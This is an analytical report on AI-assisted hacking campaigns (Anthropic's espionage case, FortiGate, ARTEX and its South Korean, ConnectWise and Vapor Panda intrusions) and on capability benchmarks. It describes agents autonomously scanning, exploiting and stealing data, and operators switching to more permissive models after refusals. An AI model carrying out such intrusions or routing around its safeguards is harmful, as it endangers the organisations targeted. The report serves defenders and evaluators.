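Many security researchers were unimpressed. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints. Investigators usually publish them, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other defenders can use them to look for the same attack. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the omission and said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a researcher known as djnn asked which tools the group had used, what it had stolen and who was at risk. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing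 stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. He also had a stake, since Meta published such models.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. That helps those organisations look for the intruders, but it doesn't let anyone else check the company's account of the intrusions.

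The attribution to China also rests partly on private evidence. Klein said the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the interests of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would choose an American model whose maker could watch what the group did. She suggested that the group may have wanted to be seen. Her point is fair, because using Claude saved the group labour but exposed the whole operation to Anthropic.

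The report's best-known figure, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, is hard to interpret. The full report applies it to "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, whereas the shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic does not say in either whether it counted actions, hours or something else. In the two examples above, the operator accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the time. The operator's share of actions would be even smaller, since the agents made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. (The summary originally said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) The 10 to 20% left for people therefore probably includes work that is not in the examples.

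It does not seem to include building the framework. Klein said people did that work and called it the hardest part of the entire system. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but stressed that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools would have done anyway. A more precise percentage would not solve this problem. A network scanner already automates nearly all the work of scanning, so if Claude starts the scanner, the scan may count as AI's work even though AI saved the operator only a few seconds. To measure uplift, Anthropic would have to compare the campaign with one run by the same group using the same tools and conventional scripts instead of AI, and it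 has no such comparison.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful and its monitoring as effective. But much of what it disclosed is unflattering, including that its safeguards did not stop the group at first and that Claude gave its users false information. The public evidence supports the claim that agents carried out long stretches of real intrusions with little supervision, but not any exact figure for how much they contributed.

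### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and many also let staff log in remotely. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a very small group, probably after money and with no known link to a state.

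The attacker searched for firewall administration pages that owners had left open to the internet, protected only by a password, and tried commonly reused passwords. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in the firewalls. A firewall's settings contain more passwords and a description of the network behind it, which the attacker could use to log in to internal systems.

The attacker then carried out a standard intrusion with public tools. The attacker's notes describe using Mimikatz through Meterpreter, Metasploit's best-known payload. At several organisations, the attacker took over the system that manages employees' accounts and copied its entire password database. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable so that victims cannot restore their files. Amazon saw what looked like preparation for ransomware but does not report a ransomware attack.

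The attacker used AI at every stage, with models from at least two companies, one mainly for programming and planning and the other for extra advice when stuck inside a network. The models produced attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates, and so many custom programs that Amazon would normally have suspected a well-funded team. The programs were not especially good. One reconnaissance tool did its basic job but failed in unusual situations, and more effort had gone into its formatting than its function.

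The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The notes record repeated failures because the owner had patched the software, closed the necessary connection or installed a version that the exploit did not fit. The models' commands were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. The final assessment of one victim's main systems was that they were "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones.

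The figure of 600 counts firewalls, some of which clearly belonged to the same large organisation or to one company that managed networks for others. Amazon says only that "multiple" organisations lost control of their account systems, so the number of intrusions that went this far may be much lower than 600.

Amazon learned all this because the attacker had left plans, stolen passwords and source code on a server that anyone could reach. Investigators discovered exploit_agent and the malware laboratory at Sophos' customer through similar mistakes. Careful attackers make fewer such mistakes, so the public cases probably overrepresent attackers who are bad at hiding.

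A third case suggests that unskilled attackers could soon do more. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 agent sessions that the research group OALABS recovered in the first half of 2026. The attacker had put the agents on someone else's server, where the server's owner found them. The attacker often gave Claude instructions as vague as "recon this", and the agent then examined the target, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested its access and collected data. The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

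The FortiGate attacker could not get an exploit to work if the first attempt failed. In this campaign, an agent could run its own code and respond to the errors, so the attacker's weakness as a programmer mattered less. He still showed poor judgement when he asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name and location. The agents blocked him most often when he tried to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got some suggestions, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything.

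### Controlled studies of novices and experts

None of these cases shows what the attackers could have done without AI. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving people similar tasks with and without a model. Three such studies distinguish novices from more experienced people.

For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack without a model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Practice from the first hour may have helped in the second, though some people were running late for meetings by then.

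*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better-designed trial at the research institute RAND. Britain's AISI commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps people who are not expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical participants attempted three complete attacks on test systems. The researchers gave half of them access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

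Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does when its source code is unavailable. Analysts use it to study malware and find flaws. Each of 24 novices and 24 experts examined two programs and had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. The researchers scored each written explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes spent.

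| Study | Effect of AI on novices | Effect of AI on more skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 22% more stages completed | 6% fewer stages completed |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completion of the easiest attack up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding gained per minute up 98% | No significant change |

Novices gained more in all three studies, but the first two are weak evidence for this. Neither difference in the Meta study was statistically significant, and RAND's estimates generally weren't either, so they could be due to chance. Almost nobody in the RAND trial completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

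The reverse-engineering result for novices was significant. With AI, their rate of understanding was statistically indistinguishable from the experts', although groups of 24 are too small to show that the two were equal. Experts did not benefit much overall, even though they had room to improve, averaging less than five points out of eight without AI. According to EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary from one of the institutions involved, AI helped experts recognise standard algorithms two to three times faster, but they often had to check or discard its other suggestions.

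Experts also followed false leads. In about 20% of the sessions, participants pursued something the model had made up, such as a nonexistent flaw, which made them take up to twice as long. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities did the most harm, and experts were among the worst affected. The models, including GPT-4o, dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at finding real flaws. But a year later, the operators of the espionage campaign still had to check their model's output for made-up findings.

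In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them either the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Half of the people with AI encountered at least one refusal from the model, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. Participants might have gained more from models without such safeguards.

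RAND's results soon became outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating the challenges in April 2026 with Claude Code, using two models from the Claude 4.6 generation. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. People given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 had nearly always failed the hard ones. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

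This was a test of agents, so it does not measure how much they help a person. Nobody was defending the systems, and at least once a model saved time by building on what an earlier model had done to the same machine. Even so, a novice who can install an agent no longer needs to understand a puzzle of this kind to solve it, and the gap between the novices and technical users in the original trial may have largely disappeared for such tasks.

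Sperisen and colleagues changed both the models and how people used them, replacing chatbots with agents. We therefore cannot tell from their comparison how much of the improvement came from better models and how much came from letting the models run the tools.

### What a hacking competition adds

Hack The Box, a training company, held a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 that did not. On the average challenge, the AI-assisted teams' success rate was 3.2 times that of the other teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69, which again suggests that weaker competitors gain more from AI.

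Hack The Box did not assign teams at random, however, and people who set up an agent for a competition may be more committed than those who sign up out of curiosity. More than half of the teams without AI solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the success rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a much smaller advantage of about 1.7 times. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

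In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams solved challenges about four times faster than human teams. Hack The Box reports a 43% speed improvement across all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. They may disagree because Hack The Box used medians, which a few very slow teams barely affect. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) also reports weaker results for less skilled teams.

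Strong teams have also been quicker to adopt agents. At a later Hack The Box event, only 54 teams had an agent, and 17 of them finished in the top 25, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The company does not claim that the agents put those teams at the top, and the agents earned only 4.6% of all points.

### New abilities, speed and scale

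AI can let attackers do something they could not do before, do familiar work faster, or attack more targets at once. Different groups gain the most in each case.

Novices gain the most new abilities from AI. The attacker in the OALABS case apparently could not have written the exploits that Claude wrote for him, and the reverse-engineering study shows a large effect under controlled conditions. As far as the public evidence shows, the Chinese group gained few new abilities, since a state espionage service can already scan networks, write exploits and steal databases. The FortiGate attacker was in between, with many new programs but little ability to make them work against a well-run network.

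The evidence on speed is mixed. RAND found that novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was significant. In the competition, the best teams gained the most speed. The difference in tools may partly explain why the results differ. RAND's participants used chatbots, which save novices a lot of reading, while the competition's teams supervised agents, and experienced people notice sooner when an agent is wasting time. Both comparisons also include only people who succeeded, so they understate AI's benefit if it helped some weak participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed.

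The campaigns are the only real evidence of scale, because participants in the studies worked on a fixed set of challenges rather than hundreds of networks. In Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator, so one person could in theory keep that many jobs running at once. Checking false findings would reduce the number, and Klein's estimate of ten people's work may be more realistic. This means a few experts in a skilled group can investigate many difficult targets at the same time.

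The FortiGate attacker used scale differently, trying common passwords on so many firewalls that even a very low success rate could be enough. Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried. Simple scripts could do this long before language models existed, and Card similarly complained that attackers still defeat badly run organisations with scripts. AI probably contributed more afterwards, when the attacker had hundreds of stolen configurations to sort through and networks to explore. Amazon believes, though it has not measured this, that the operation would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

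The distinction affects how much ordinary precautions protect a company. If Tarnfield Freight had a FortiGate firewall, closing the firewall's administration page to the internet or requiring a second login factor would probably have sent the FortiGate attacker elsewhere. The same measures would slow down an espionage group that had chosen Tarnfield, but that group would have no reason to switch to another freight company. It could leave its agents looking for a different way in, which would take a few more minutes of an operator's time.

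## ARTEX: an AI penetration-testing framework used in attacks

Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the hardest part of the 2025 espionage campaign was building the framework that connected Claude to the hacking tools. In late July 2026, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a framework of this kind, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could download it for free. Attackers were using it by August. The engineer withdrew it on 8 October, but on 13 November the FBI warned that it was still spreading and that attackers were using it against organisations worldwide.

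### How ARTEX works

The engineer, who goes by Autumn-27, already maintained ScopeSentry, a widely used Chinese program that finds an organisation's internet-facing machines and checks them for flaws. ARTEX adds AI agents to that work, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). The Record identified the engineer as Li Puhua. His employer, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, says ARTEX began as a personal project.

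According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the user names a target and describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the goal into smaller tasks and assigns them to agents, which run existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. A dashboard lets the user watch and intervene. In the version CrowdStrike studied, a main agent passed work to planner and worker agents, which kept their findings in a shared record.

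A tester at Tarnfield Freight could ask ARTEX whether an outsider can reach the customer records. One agent might examine the delivery portal while another examines the email system, and both could use any password that either one found.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The user connects it to an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek, and can switch to another if that model refuses to help.

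### The South Korean banks

CrowdStrike published the first detailed account of an ARTEX campaign on 7 October. From late September, an attacker had used ARTEX to find flaws in South Korean financial companies' systems and break in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, running it with other companies' models in some sessions, and asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that trade in stolen Korean data.

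The attacker got into one bank through a service that lets brokers check on loan applications, and into another through a system for employees' phones. The FBI later wrote that ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems like these, supplier portals and old services. Tarnfield's delivery portal would be a typical example.

The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that at least nine banks either said they had been targeted or were named as targets in local media. Far fewer have reported losing data. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 people, Yegaram Savings Bank on 40,000 and Kookmin Bank on 119. The FBI puts the total number of people affected at about 67,000.

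CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker, like the one in the OALABS case, had asked for help with a résumé, which listed an age of 26 and a city in southern China. The security company Arete attributes the attacks to Storm-3358, a group that Microsoft places in Cambodia, so the attacker's identity is still uncertain.

### The arrested ring

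On 26 October police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of attacking about 90 South Korean organisations since September 2025, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. The suspects allegedly took 8.2 million records. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), police suspect the seven used AI tools against 60 of the targets. They demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations, but Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt* reports that only one paid.

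iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) states that the ring mostly used ARTEX. This is doubtful. The police accounts in the Korean press mention only AI tools in general, and ARTEX did not exist for the first ten months of the attacks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that the alleged ringleader began using AI heavily in August, which would fit with ARTEX's release but doesn't prove a connection. He was no novice either, having worked as a penetration tester.

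### ConnectWise: 2,250 attempts and 162 confirmed break-ins

ConnectWise sells software to the IT firms that smaller companies hire to run their computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies those companies' Microsoft 365 email and files, so each customer must give it broad access. In October attackers obtained one of the service's credentials. It worked for every customer that had approved the service, as the security company Huntress explains in iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). ConnectWise has not said how the attackers got the credential.

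Microsoft attributed the attack on 21 October to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. It said the group had used ARTEX to speed up scanning, password guessing and the misuse of applications' access rights.

The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 Microsoft tenants, which are organisations' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud, and some reports described these attempts as break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI's alert, the compromise "enabled access" to all of these tenants, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) summarises the same alert as describing attempted sign-ins. Microsoft's own wording supports NDTV Profit's account.

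By 16 October Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. A day later it reported activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successful sign-ins, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Huntress sees only part of the market, so the true number may be higher. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers took data.

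Another widely repeated figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, seems to belong to a different part of the operation. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as giving this rate for the 2,250 tenants. But Microsoft's detailed findings give the same number as the peak of a password-guessing attack on 327 accounts at eight organisations, four days before the main sweep. That attack made more than 151,000 guesses, all of which failed. With the stolen credential, the attackers no longer had to guess, and they made about 200 sign-ins in four minutes, a much slower rate.

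It is hard to tell what AI contributed to the sweep. Huntress saw sign-ins a few seconds apart in a fixed order, which its researchers said suggested "a script working from a target list". Attackers could write such a script long before ARTEX existed. Microsoft has better evidence of speed from the group's wider campaign against hundreds of organisations. Most of those attacks failed, but in several the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

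### Vapor Panda: between nine and 140 victims

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group it has followed since 2021. On 17 October the group began using ARTEX, and over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single control server. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

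CrowdStrike confirmed that the group installed a backdoor at nine organisations after breaking in. The company also told CyberScoop it had moderate confidence that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports both figures but states the 140 as fact. The true number of victims is probably higher than nine, since investigators cannot examine every target's network, but the evidence for the other 131 or so is weaker.

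| Campaign | Targeted | Breached |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | At least 9 banks | At least 3 that reported losses |
| ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 tenants | 162 confirmed, with more than 300 successful sign-ins reported later |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 including likely cases |

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said an intruder working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. The agents could follow several routes into a network at once and switch when one failed. Many of their commands may have been useless, so the higher rate does not mean they were nearly 40 times as productive.

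A person still directed the work, giving the agent instructions in Chinese at important points, according to transcripts described in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). In an attack on one Greek government body, the operator supplied a file from 2022 containing keys that the organisation had apparently never changed, and the agent used them to read its email. The group already had the stolen file and knew its value, advantages a beginner could not have gained by downloading a tool.

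### What ten exposed databases show

The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX systems whose operators had left their databases open to the internet. The databases held the operators' instructions and the agents' messages, so they reveal more about how much people did than an investigation of a victim's network could. Most operators set a goal and then did little except ask about progress.

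The operator of the busiest campaign tried to steal cryptocurrency. The operator set 292 objectives, and over four days the agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 security findings with little or no further prompting. The agents made no money. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), they sometimes mistook a normal reply from a payment system for proof that they had stolen something.

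In another campaign, two ARTEX systems attacked ten services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially, from 14 to 29 October. They took more than 300 of the certificates that developers use to sign apps, but only three suited the attacker's purpose. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports Check Point's estimate that the models cost $700 to $1,500, which is about $230 to $500 per usable certificate. A third operator used agents against 13 websites that trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games. In about five days, the agents collected more than 190,000 sets of login data, of which perhaps 6,000 still worked.

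The certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a million tokens cost the attacker 2 to 4 cents. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would have cost roughly $27 to $58 at the same rate. The real cost depends on the models, one of which CrowdStrike could not identify, and Meyers thinks the group may have run some on its own hardware. Even ten times the estimate would be a small expense for an espionage service.

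These campaigns also qualify the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. The agents found and exploited serious flaws for operators who gave them very little guidance, but making money from a break-in took judgement that the agents lacked and the operators did not supply. The most damaging known cases involve established espionage groups.

### Cheap models and exposed consoles

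The FBI found that attackers mostly connect ARTEX to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as citing the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Check Point's databases are consistent with this finding. Three of the ten systems had American models set up, and researchers saw safeguards intervene only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models, so the refusal did little to hinder the attacker. Other attackers steal access to commercial models, and Amazon's decoy systems detected ARTEX agents doing this in October.

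The alert also reports that more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels operators use to direct the agents, were open to the public internet in early November. The Record credits that figure to Censys, an internet-scanning company, but Censys published a count of 1,465, and the figure is closer to the 1,608 that Check Point found. About 650 of the consoles Censys counted were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which may belong to very few operators. The remaining 815 or so looked distinct. Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses, but only as possible hosts.

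These counts do not show how many attackers use ARTEX. The Censys researcher Silas Cutler said some consoles may belong to authorised testers, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that 155 of the machines also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat, such as Cobalt Strike. However, that class includes ScopeSentry, a scanner from ARTEX's developer that an honest user of ARTEX might well have installed too. The counts also miss private installations, and a careful attacker would keep theirs private because ARTEX does not need a public console.

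### Why withdrawing ARTEX did not stop it

Li withdrew ARTEX the day after CrowdStrike's report. He condemned the attacks, denied any part in them and said he had built the program for authorised testing. He also said that public updates would end and that later versions would not be open source.

H. D. Moore could have defended Metasploit in much the same way, and the defence is partly convincing. ARTEX does what testers need, and nothing published suggests that Li helped the attackers. The original GitHub page also told users not to test real online systems, and to use ARTEX only for personal learning, code research and checks on their own machines. But these terms would rule out most professional penetration tests, which is the use Li says he intended. The notice also could not stop attackers, because anybody could download ARTEX without giving a reason. Fortra, by contrast, checks prospective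 buyers of Cobalt Strike.

The program had been public for about ten weeks by then. GitHub lets users make copies of a project, called forks, which can remain available after the original is removed. Datadog's researchers found that ARTEX had passed 12,000 forks before Li withdrew it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Many were probably never used, but one working copy is enough for the program to spread again. The FBI lists forks, archived copies, translated versions and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, among the current ways to get ARTEX.

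The certificate campaign began six days after the withdrawal, and Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days after it. Police and Fortra could act against stolen copies of Cobalt Strike because those copies were illegal, but people had obtained ARTEX from its developer.

An old copy of ARTEX may stay useful without updates because much of its ability comes from the outside model. Someone with the July version can connect it to a better model next year. A framework like Metasploit slowly loses value without updates, as owners patch the flaws its exploits target. The commercial edition gives paying users another source of the software.

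### CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI, PentAGI and CAIRN

Attackers would still have alternatives without ARTEX. The best-documented is CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, which Censys found on 70 of the machines running ARTEX. The security company Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking attackers using CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America.

Help Net Security, citing Kaspersky, reports that the attackers first broke in manually, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed software that let an AI agent send commands to the network, the agent secured its access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, took passwords and copied out a database in under an hour. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after bringing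 in the agent. The model ran on the attackers' own server, and the program on the victim's machine only carried out the model's commands, so a search of that machine for AI software would have found nothing.

HexStrike AI connects models to more than 150 security tools. In 2025, people on criminal forums claimed to have used it against flaws in Citrix equipment within hours of their disclosure. Google has since found attackers using the framework in intrusions it investigated, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

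There is much less evidence that PentAGI and CAIRN have been used in attacks. Censys found PentAGI on some of the same machines as ARTEX, which suggests that the machines' operators were trying several frameworks but is not evidence that they attacked anyone with PentAGI. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* names CAIRN and ARTEX as free tools whose release this year coincided with a rise in attacks. There seems to be no public account of a specific attack using either PentAGI or CAIRN.

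### More attacks, but few new methods

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with a few days of the month left. These counts depend on who the company's customers are and what its analysts know to look for. Its analysts had just learned to recognise ARTEX, so they may have identified attacks in October that they would have missed in September. A single campaign against many organisations could also account for much of the increase.

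On 5 December the FBI issued a second, broader warning that attackers had been using AI tools since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, with limited human involvement. The day before, The New York Times had reported that American officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX in several breaches of government systems. Those systems included an unclassified one at the CIA and an FBI database of warrants and background checks, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the suspicion, and China denies it.

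Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported a marked rise in such attacks in November, some of which had broken into systems or knocked services offline. The NCSC found no new flaws or tools in the attacks. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the change was that attackers could work quickly and persistently at low cost. They mostly looked for exposed services, weak passwords and other problems that organisations had put off fixing for years.

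The NCSC's description fits the known ARTEX cases better than it fits the PaperCut campaign or Google's exploit_agent, in which agents wrote new exploits from recent patches. It is also consistent with the American warnings. Meyers, whose company published some of the most alarming figures, likewise told Korea JoongAng Daily (*China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*) that the main danger is the speed and scale of existing methods, and that defenders can still detect them. The FBI also describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, but warns that defenders may not have time to act on the alerts.

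Old methods can do more damage when they become cheap. An attacker with limited time has to choose targets, so a company like Tarnfield could go years without anyone trying its forgotten supplier login. Agents like those in the certificate campaign, which cost roughly $50 to $100 a day, can try that login along with many others. The Greek government body's keys had been usable for about four years, and anyone who held the file could have tried them by hand. Vapor Panda got to them in an 11-day campaign, while its agents were working on some 200 other organisations.

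## The Last Ones and ExploitBench: how cyber capability is measured

What an attacker can do with a framework like ARTEX depends largely on the model connected to it. Governments and AI companies test models, ideally before release, to find out how much they could help an attacker. One of the best-known tests is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Britain's AISI built to see whether a model can complete an intrusion. Another is ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser to measure how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working exploit.

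### The Last Ones

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It first asked them questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and find hidden text. AISI has 95 similar narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the best models have solved all the basic ones since at least February 2026. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected organisations, completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

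A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step can still lose track of the overall attack. The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

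AISI measures the average number of steps a model completes and counts how many attempts reach the end. Counting steps matters because a test that records only success can't distinguish a model that fails at once from one that nearly finishes. OpenAI had this problem in August 2025, when its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that all current models scored 0% on its five simulated networks. The model card also gave results with hints so that there was something to compare.

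AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), produced the most recent figures for The Last Ones in a joint evaluation, which CAISI (2026) published in July. The table covers closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
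| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Best US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the network. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. A model with a 50% chance of finishing each attempt would still complete three or fewer out of ten about one time in six. AISI first reported two completions for GPT-5.5 and later three, and neither number is much more informative than the other. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress because it also includes the failed attempts.

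CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The scores therefore measure the help available to someone who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model, which is more than an ordinary customer would get.

### ExploitBench

Many earlier tests gave a model full marks for making a program crash. A crash shows that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants to run code on the victim's machine, which can be much harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores progress between a crash and running code with 16 marks, grouped into five ascending levels.

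All 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Edge and many other programs use V8 too, so Google has put a lot of work into protecting it and pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The flaws are n-days, and the model receives a short description, the source code and the patch, which is similar to what the PaperCut attacker started with. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley set no limit on cost or time because AI companies' prices and speeds vary for reasons unrelated to a model's skill.

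Software scores the submissions without a human or AI judge. It uses secret values that change on every check, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or copying an old answer. These checks rejected 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address.

Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The table shows how many flaws had at least one attempt that reached each level. The sandbox is a closed-off area of memory meant to contain the damage from a flaw.

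| Level | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Got beyond the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran code of its choice | 0 | 0 | 18 |

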